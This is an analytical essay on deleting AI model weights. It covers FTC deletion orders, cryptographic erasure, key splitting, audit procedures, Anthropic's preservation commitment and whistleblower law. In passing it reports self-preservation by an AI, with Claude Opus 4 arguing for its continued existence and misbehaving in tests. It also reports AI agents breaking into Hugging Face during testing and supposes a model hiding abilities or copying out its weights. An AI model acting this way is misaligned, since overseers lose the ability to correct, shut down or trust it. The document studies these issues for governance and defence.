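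Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, finalized in 2021, gave the company 90 days to destroy every model it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. Everalbum also had to swear in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. It could keep material the law required, such as evidence for a lawsuit, but had to describe this material and swear to its destruction once the obligation ended.

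The next order concerned Kurbo, a weight-management app for children owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. A court approved the order on 3 March 2022, according to the FTC. WW and Kurbo had 90 days to destroy any models they had built with personal information collected from children through the app, and also had to provide a sworn statement, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). Mintz lists a similar settlement with Edmodo, an education technology company.

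In December 2023 the FTC announced a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for shoplifters. The FTC's *Decision and Order* gave Rite Aid 45 days to destroy the images and any models derived from them, and again required a sworn statement. Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to identify everyone outside government who had received the images or models, tell them to delete the material and demand written confirmation. It then had to forward any replies to the FTC. The Everalbum order has no provision for copies held by others.

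None of the three deletion clauses requires an outsider to search the company's systems. The settlement did let the FTC investigate Everalbum by demanding records within ten days, interviewing anyone at the company who agreed to talk, and posing as a customer. But Everalbum had apparently deleted everything before these powers took effect. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* says the company had already reported deleting the data and algorithms when the FTC made the settlement final. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, confirmed the deletion in a compliance report in January 2022. The FTC published a redacted version, as it had promised the World Privacy Forum, according to *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

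Mintz concludes that the compliance report shows FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The report is decent evidence that Paravision's managers deleted the models they knew about, because lying would have been a crime. It is weaker evidence that no employee secretly kept a copy, because a manager who didn't know about the copy would not commit perjury by swearing that the model was gone.

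The Everalbum order bound employees as well as the company, but only those who knew about it. Everalbum had to give copies to its directors, officers and the managers responsible for the conduct in question, and collect signed acknowledgements. An engineer without managerial duties might never have received a copy. A company that deletes a dangerous model could easily improve on this by having everyone with access to the weights sign to confirm they received the order.

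The FTC's purpose is to stop a company from profiting from a forbidden model, and a sworn statement suits that purpose better than it would suit a deletion for safety. A company that sells such a model risks exposure by customers, competitors or former staff, and a copy that nobody uses does little damage. But if the aim is to keep a dangerous model out of circulation, even an unused copy means the deletion has failed.

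The most recent case relied even more on the company's word. In March 2026 the dating site OkCupid settled with the FTC over photos it had given in 2014 to Clarifai, which makes face recognition software. Clarifai, which was not accused of wrongdoing, certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. Nine days later it told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on it, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. On the day of the settlement, the FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people saw deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", as quoted in Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. He added that all options were still open.

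### The certificates Facebook accepted

Deletion certificates proved unreliable in the Cambridge Analytica affair. In 2015 Facebook learned that Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had collected its users' data through a personality quiz and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook demanded that both destroy the data and certify that they had, and both provided the certification. In March 2018 the *New York Times* and the *Observer* reported that copies still existed, and the *Times* said it had seen some of the raw data. Cambridge Analytica maintained that it had deleted everything.

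A sworn statement to the FTC deserves more confidence than Facebook's certificates, which were private assurances made without the threat of a perjury charge. But both depend on what the signer knows and is willing to say. The surviving data became known because a former employee talked to journalists, not because anyone had checked the certificates.

In 2019, the FTC issued its own order requiring Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and the algorithms it had derived from them. According to Mintz, this was the first time the FTC had ordered a company to delete algorithms. By then the company had collapsed and its staff had moved on, so hardly anyone was left to carry out the order or be held accountable for it.

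### Destroying the key instead of the file

Cryptographic erasure lets engineers delete a model without overwriting every drive. The storage system encrypts everything it writes with a random key, so the drives hold only unreadable data. A server running the model obtains the key and decrypts the weights into its memory. To delete the model, engineers destroy every copy of the key. The system often encrypts this key with a second one, called a wrapping key. Engineers can then destroy the wrapping key instead, provided nobody has a usable copy of the original key.

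Once the key is erased, the encrypted file remains, but reading it would require guessing the key or breaking the encryption. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, which is far too many to guess. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that erasing the key typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive. This may also be the only option in a cloud, where customers can't reach the physical drives. If a company gives each model its own key, it can delete one model without affecting the others on the same drives.

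Erasing a model by destroying its encryption key works only if every copy of the key is destroyed, including backups and copies that a third party holds for emergencies. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on this method if somebody stored sensitive data on the device before turning on encryption, or if nobody knows whether that happened. According to NIST (2025), the final guidance, published in September 2025, clarifies when organisations may use keys managed outside the device.

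Destroying the key also does nothing to copies that somebody has already decrypted. A running model stays in the server's memory until an operator shuts it down, and an engineer who saved a decrypted checkpoint still has it. Cryptographic erasure works best for forgotten backups and old drives, which hold only encrypted data. It is much less useful against a builder whose job involves handling decrypted weights.

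Erasing a model by destroying its encryption key can make it easier for an insider to secretly keep the model. A 256-bit key can be written on a slip of paper as 64 letters and digits, which no limit on outbound data would catch. The key is worthless without the encrypted file, but a company that trusts the erasure may leave that file in its backups for years. The company should therefore keep the key in hardware that never reveals it, and also delete the encrypted file when it can.

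### How many people should hold the key?

A company can also divide the key among several people so that none of them can read the model alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. The company splits the key into *n* shares and chooses a threshold, *k*. Any *k* shares are enough to recover the key, while *k* − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

With a threshold of two, the method uses a straight line. Suppose the key is 7 and the company picks the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives five people the points (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16), (4, 19) and (5, 22). Anyone with the first two points can work out that the line rises by 3 at each step, so the key, its value at *x* = 0, is 10 − 3 = 7. Someone with only one point can't find the key, because a line through that point could start at any value. For a threshold of three, the company uses a curve that takes three points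 to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a single share doesn't narrow down the possibilities.

To delete the model, the company must destroy at least *n* − *k* + 1 of the *n* shares, so that fewer than *k* remain. Any *k* holders who refuse to destroy theirs can keep the model if they also have the encrypted file.

The table compares three arrangements with five holders. It assumes that each holder has a 10 per cent chance of secretly refusing a deletion order and a separate 10 per cent chance of accidentally losing their share while the company still wants the model. Both figures are invented, and the calculation treats the holders as independent.

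| Shares needed to recover the key | Shares to destroy | Refusers who can keep the model | Chance that refusers keep it | Chance that accidents destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If the company requires all five shares to use the model, a single obedient holder is enough to carry out a deletion. But a single lost share also destroys a model that may have cost a fortune to train, and any holder who considers the model dangerous can destroy it without permission. If two shares are enough, the company is very unlikely to lose the model by accident, but two friends can agree to save it. Requiring three of five is a sensible compromise for most models. If the company is storing a model only for a last round of research before deleting it, requiring all five may be better, because an accidental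 loss would matter less.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the holders act independently. Five people from the team that built the model may share the same attachment to it, or talk each other into saving it. Choosing holders from different departments, with one or two from outside the company, should make them less likely to refuse together.

Splitting the key suits a model in storage much better than one in daily use. Each time the company runs the model, a machine has to reassemble the key, and anyone who controls that machine may be able to copy the key or the decrypted weights. The company also can't tell whether a holder who reports destroying a share kept a copy. But one dishonest holder can't rebuild the key from a single share when the threshold is two or more.

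### A deletion that others can audit

A good procedure can make a secret copy harder to keep and easier to find. It should begin with a written order that specifies which versions and partners' copies count as "the model", covers encryption keys, and lists anything the company must keep by law.

The company should inventory its models before it announces the deletion order, while nobody has a reason to hide anything. Asking the builders for a list could reveal the plan, unless the company already inventories all its models every few months. It can also record a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the contents. Nobody can rebuild the model from the hash, so the company can keep the hash after the deletion and use it to search for identical files.

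One person should then delete the model while another, from a different team, watches and compares each item with the inventory. Neither should have built the model. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each erased device, listing its serial number, the method and tool used, and the name and signature of whoever checked the result. They also distinguish between checking that the erasure finished without errors and judging whether it covered all the data. The second check matters more here, because an engineer can fully erase one drive while a copy of the model remains on another.

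A search some months later can find copies the inventory missed. The company can look for the recorded hashes, try to restore the model from its backups, and review its logs for large transfers made before the announcement. Compressing or encrypting a copy changes its hash, so investigators should also look for large files that nobody can explain. They should ask staff directly, since asking eventually led the CIA to its toxin.

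A search that finds no copies is only moderately reassuring. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody kept a copy, and that a search of the company's own systems would find 80 per cent of the copies there. If half of hidden copies are kept at people's homes, which the search doesn't cover, it has only a 40 per cent chance of finding a copy that exists. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that a copy exists is 0.10 × 0.60 ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90), or about 6 per cent. Searching the same systems again would barely lower that figure, because it would still miss any copy kept at home.

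AI companies have publicly adopted some of these measures, though mainly to prevent theft. Anthropic's two-party authorisation and central security logs could help with witnessing the deletion and with the later search. The register of weights in the EU's Code of Practice could serve as the inventory. xAI uses deletion certificates for departing employees, though it alleges that Li's certificate was false.

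Because Anthropic has promised to preserve the models it releases publicly, it would mostly need a deletion procedure for models it has never released. Outsiders know least about these models and might not even know they exist, so the company would have to invite an outside witness to convince anyone else that it had deleted one.

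## Can staff save a model, or oppose its deletion, without breaking the rules?

Staff don't have to rescue a model that their employer has promised to keep. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic described this as a small and cheap first step. It still retires older models because, although storing weights costs little, the cost of keeping models available to users rises roughly in line with the number of models.

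The company gave four reasons. Some users find a particular model especially useful or appealing even after a better one appears. Researchers can still learn from old models, particularly by comparing them with new ones. Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic called its most speculative reason. The fourth was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but it misbehaved when the testers left it no ethical options. Anthropic hopes that a gentler way of retiring models will give later ones less reason to resist.

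Anthropic also interviews models when it retires them. It asks each model about its development and use, records any preferences about future models, and stores the transcripts with the weights, but it does not promise to act on what the model says. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who valued a particular model, and the company took steps to do both.

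The promise would protect a restricted model that staff rely on, such as Claude Mythos Preview, but apparently not an early checkpoint or an experimental version that only one team used. Those are the versions a researcher is most likely to think of as "mine". The announcement also makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. That was hard to reconcile with a clause in Anthropic's safety policy under which the company would delete a model it could not protect from theft. Anthropic dropped the clause in 2026.

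### What happened to Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company went further than it had promised. It kept the model available to all paying users of its website, and to developers who asked for access. In its retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog and agreed to post weekly essays there for at least three months. Staff review the essays but do not edit them.

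Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many people "both inside and outside Anthropic" were fond of it. This is one of the few public signs that staff at a leading company are attached to a particular model. Nobody has said whether employees lobbied for the decision, but those who wanted Opus 3 to stay got most of what they could have wanted without breaking a rule. They can't count on the same result next time, because Anthropic said it was not committing to similar steps for every model.

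Other companies had not made a comparable promise when Anthropic announced its own. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a post in his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz called the steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". It is unclear whether any developer has followed since. OpenAI evidently still had GPT-4o's weights when it restored that model in August 2025, but having kept them does not oblige it to keep them in the future.

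### The case for keeping everything

Mowshowitz thinks keeping old models has obvious benefits for users and researchers, and adds that the models are part of history. He also makes a broader safety argument, that future models will learn from their training data how companies treated earlier ones, and may cooperate more readily with a company that treated them well. People can accept these arguments without believing that current models are conscious.

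Even people who find the welfare argument absurd can support the policy. Mowshowitz quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who described current models as a "stateless bag of floating point numbers" and could not take seriously the idea that Claude 3 Opus had morally relevant preferences about its retirement, but was entirely in favour of archiving weights. A company can therefore promise to preserve its models without its staff agreeing on whether they are conscious.

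Others wanted much more, and some replied that Anthropic should publish its retired models, which would also satisfy believers in open science. Mowshowitz considers this unreasonable because the weights contain trade secrets, and he doubts that it would be good for the models, since anyone could then do anything to them. He is more sympathetic to the complaint that the promise lasts only as long as the company, and suggests that Anthropic commit to having somebody else take over the weights if it fails. Without that commitment, an engineer at a collapsing company might reasonably fear that nobody will look after the files.

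### What if the model turns out to be dangerous?

In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström grants that the four reasons add up to a considerable case. He then imagines that Anthropic releases a model and discovers months later that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons. He argues that this is plausible because tests before release can miss abilities, and a capable model might hide them. Anthropic would have to shut the model down fast. Keeping the weights might then be "unacceptably reckless", since a thief could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in that situation and, if the situation is plausible enough, should not have made the promise at all.

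He also rejects the safety reason, arguing that if a company has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking its AI into dangerous behaviour, it should never have deployed that AI. This seems right as advice about what to build, but it is less helpful to a company that already has such a model or can't tell whether it does. For that company, a cheap precaution may still be worth taking.

A reader replied to Häggström that the company could move the dangerous model to a maximum-security site with no network connection, let safety researchers study it there, and set a date for permanent deletion. This would make theft over the internet very difficult and preserve the chance to learn why the model was dangerous. It would not prevent theft by the researchers at the site, who would be the kind of insiders discussed here. Whoever controls the deletion date could also postpone it, as governments have done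 since the 1990s with the destruction of the last smallpox stocks.

*Model weight preservation*, an essay on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, calls Häggström's worry "fairly compelling" and proposes a milder remedy, a promise to preserve weights with exceptions for safety. An absolute promise might make it easier to bargain with AI systems, but a promise with exceptions is more credible, because nobody would believe that a company would honour an absolute one in a catastrophe.

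The exception is hard to write. If managers can invoke it whenever they call a model unsafe, the promise will reassure no one, but if they can almost never invoke it, Häggström's objection still applies. The company could name the test results that would trigger deletion, require approval from people outside the team that built the model, and say who can hear an appeal. Staff would then know, before they grew attached to a model, what might lead to its deletion.

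### Would storage do the model any good?

*Model weight preservation* welcomes Anthropic's promise as a precedent but doubts that storing the weights helps the model itself. If somebody kept your DNA after you died and later used it to create people who led happy lives, you would not survive as one of them, and their happiness would not make up for harm done to you. Weights might be related to whatever has experiences in much the way DNA is related to a person.

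One reply is that a model's weights, unlike a person's DNA, encode its psychology. The blogger answers that if a distant galaxy contained an exact double of you, with your genes and psychology, the double's survival still wouldn't be yours.

What staff would need to save depends on what the morally important being would be. If it is the model as a mathematical object, nobody can destroy it, any more than they can destroy the number 2. If it is the model running on one particular set of chips, the company would have to keep those chips and stop using them for anything else. Three chatbots told the blogger that storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost under $100 a year, and that preserving all the hardware that runs it would cost between a million and a hundred million times as much. Chatbots' guesses are poor evidence for the exact figures, but the gap is surely enormous. If the being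 is a single conversation, spread across several machines, saving the weights on one of them probably wouldn't save it.

Storage looks better if a being can survive in anything that it causes to have most of its psychology. Copying weights from one machine to another is that kind of cause, so the original might survive in a preserved copy. The blogger takes this possibility seriously and suggests keeping the first machine that held the weights, since all later copies descend from it. Even on this view, the copies on other machines may be separate beings that would not survive in one stored file.

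This uncertainty is a reason to store a harmless model cheaply rather than delete it, because a company can improve its arrangements later only if it still has the file. But the same uncertainty applies equally to a copy on an engineer's private drive.

### Would an official copy stop people making secret ones?

Staff may be less likely to keep a secret copy of a model when they know that the company will keep one, but nobody seems to have tested this. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention employees, but it does note that models misbehaved when they had no other recourse, and people may be similar. The nearest historical evidence is the case of Nathan Gordon, who proposed a lawful way to store the CIA's shellfish toxin and kept it secretly only after his superior rejected the idea. He might not have hidden it if his superior had agreed, but a single case cannot establish this, especially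 since most of the account comes from Gordon himself.

The effect of an official copy should also depend on the employee's motive. It largely satisfies a researcher who can't bear to see years of work vanish, or someone who fears an irreversible wrong to the model. It does little for someone who believes in open science and wants others to have the weights, and nothing for someone who plans to sell them. An employee who distrusts the company may consider its promise to keep the copy worthless, particularly if only managers can check that the file still exists. Such an employee would have less reason to keep a private copy if an outside custodian held the official one, or if an auditor confirmed each year that the stored files matched their recorded hashes.

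The largest weakness of preservation is that it covers only the easy cases. A company that keeps its harmless old models removes a motive for staff to save them, but it had little reason to delete those models anyway. When it decides that a model is too dangerous to store, it must make an exception or break its promise, and staff who trusted the promise may be more disappointed than if they had never heard it. A policy that states the exception from the start should reduce this risk.

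### When deletion itself is unlawful

An engineer can sometimes object that the company is not legally allowed to delete a model. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep evidence relevant to it. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, if the company carelessly loses electronic evidence that cannot be replaced, and the loss harms the other side's case, a judge can order a remedy. If the company destroyed the evidence to keep it from its opponent, the judge can tell the jury to assume it was unfavorable to the company, or decide the case against the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

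A model's weights can be relevant evidence. An author alleging copyright infringement may want to test whether the model reproduces a book, and the victim of an attack by AI agents may want to know how the model behaves in similar conditions. An official inquiry is also a real risk. In *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, Constantin (2026) notes that the US Federal Trade Commission had been questioning OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies about the safety of their products. A company facing such questions should ask its lawyers before deleting any model the questions cover. Records of what the model did may sometimes be enough, but the lawyers, and perhaps a judge, should decide that.

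The duty to preserve evidence falls on the company and gives no employee a right to a private copy. An engineer who thinks a deletion would destroy evidence should tell the legal department in writing and ask for written instructions before going ahead. If the model is also dangerous, the company can ask the court to approve a sealed copy in isolated storage, or tests by an independent expert followed by deletion. Someone could misuse the claim that a model is evidence to delay its deletion indefinitely, so the lawyers should record which case requires the model and review whether to keep it when that case ends.

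### Taking an objection up the chain

Most objections to a deletion don't involve anything illegal. An engineer thinks the company is making a mistake and wants someone to reconsider. They can ask their manager, the executive in charge of safety, or the board. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust could at least ask questions. OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in 2024 to advise its full board on critical decisions, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

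Going to the board can be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo warning that the company needed to protect its weights and methods against espionage, and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. He says human resources gave him an official warning for doing so (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #8*). OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He later said the reason was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). A company that wants objections to reach its board could promise in writing not to discipline anyone for sending one.

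Staff can also resign and explain why. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher attracted wide attention by resigning with a warning about existential risk from AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic's chief executive then called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so. The resignation may not have caused the pledges, which also followed a series of alarming incidents. Still, the episode suggests that resigning publicly can attract more attention than secretly keeping a copy of a model.

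### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws protect people who report danger or wrongdoing, so they are far more useful to an employee who thinks a company is keeping a dangerous model than to one who wants to save a model from deletion. An engineer who says that a model is valuable, or that it can suffer, is usually not reporting danger or wrongdoing. The main exception is an engineer who reports that the company is illegally destroying evidence.

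California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only runs the storage systems may not be covered. Protected employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to act, and large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. Employees need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law's requirements or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, criticise the threshold for "catastrophic", which they give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

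A 2019 EU directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in many areas, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Workers can report internally or go straight to the authorities, and can go public in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger. The directive does not excuse someone who commits a separate crime to get the information, so it is a poor defence for breaking into a system to copy a model.

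The United States has no general federal law protecting whistleblowers in private companies. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that many of the risks that worry AI staff are not illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to people's health or safety. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protection, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both proposals were still pending in August. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues.

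Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to act before a disaster, and their examples show why formal rights may not be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026, the company dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can rarely tell which account is true, and neither can an employee deciding whether to speak up.

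### Showing a secret is different from keeping one

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is not liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity also covers secrets in court documents filed under seal. It does not cover posting a secret online or giving it to a journalist, so if Blake Lemoine's LaMDA transcript was a trade secret, the act would not have protected him when he published it. The act also does not authorise otherwise illegal conduct, such as breaking into a system.

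Keeping a model at home meets none of these conditions, because the engineer has disclosed nothing. Handing the weights to an official would come closer to meeting them, but an official investigating a suspected crime will usually need test results, messages and the location of the files, and can demand the weights from the company. An engineer who thinks the authorities must have the weights should ask a lawyer before copying anything. If the engineer also wanted to save the model, it would be harder to argue that the sole purpose was to report a violation.

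### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The line between permitted and forbidden disclosure can be unclear, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff in October 2026 showed. They were the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and the programme manager Jasmine Wang. Constantin recounts that an unnamed source told Bloomberg the three had allegedly given company details, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models. OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

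Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent evaluation group, to examine the incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and wrote that "talking to METR was my job," but he said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with the group.

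The other two gave different accounts. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not finished removing it after she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring. In a letter published on 8 October, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also denied leaking to the press concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its short-term corporate interests.

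OpenAI rejected this account the next day. It said a thorough investigation had found clear violations and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has not published the details, perhaps because they concern confidential information or named employees. Without them, outsiders cannot judge whether the three broke a clear rule or did their jobs in a way that managers came to dislike.

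The published accounts concern information and include no accusation that the three copied weights or resisted a deletion. The cases still matter to anyone who wants to object lawfully, because staff who cannot tell which disclosure led to their colleagues losing their jobs may decide that all contact with outside evaluators is dangerous. That would be a loss even if OpenAI was right about all three, since outside evaluators are among the few people who could advise a board to keep or delete a model they didn't build. The company could reduce the damage without discussing individuals by publishing what its staff may share with evaluators and who can approve sharing more.

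### Does fair treatment prevent harm?

Some evidence suggests that people steal less from an employer that explains its decisions. In a study published in 1990, the psychologist Jerald Greenberg compared factories owned by an American manufacturer that had temporarily cut pay by 15 per cent at two of them after losing contracts. Managers at one explained the reasons fully and expressed regret, while managers at the other gave a cursory explanation. Theft rose at both compared with a factory where pay had not changed, but it rose less where managers had explained the cut fully.

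The study is unusually relevant because workers at both factories suffered the same loss but received different explanations. But the company applied each treatment to a whole factory, so other differences between the sites could have contributed. The workers were also taking ordinary goods after losing money, which is very different from saving a model believed to be a person. Greenberg's result is consistent with the CERT researchers' account of employees who steal after a disappointment, and with the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, where the board gave staff almost no explanation. No comparable study of AI companies is known, so the size of any benefit there is a guess.

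A company applying this to a deletion could tell staff what danger it has found and give them a few weeks to object in writing. Someone who neither built the model nor profits from it could then answer the objections. In the meantime, the weights would stay in isolated storage so that the people objecting couldn't copy them. If the details are too dangerous to share widely, a few trusted colleagues from other teams could examine them and tell the rest whether the evidence is convincing.

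A fair hearing should help most with people who are hurt or confused by the decision. It will help less with someone who is certain that deletion is killing, since they may still consider it murder if the hearing goes against them. But the company would know who strongly objects.
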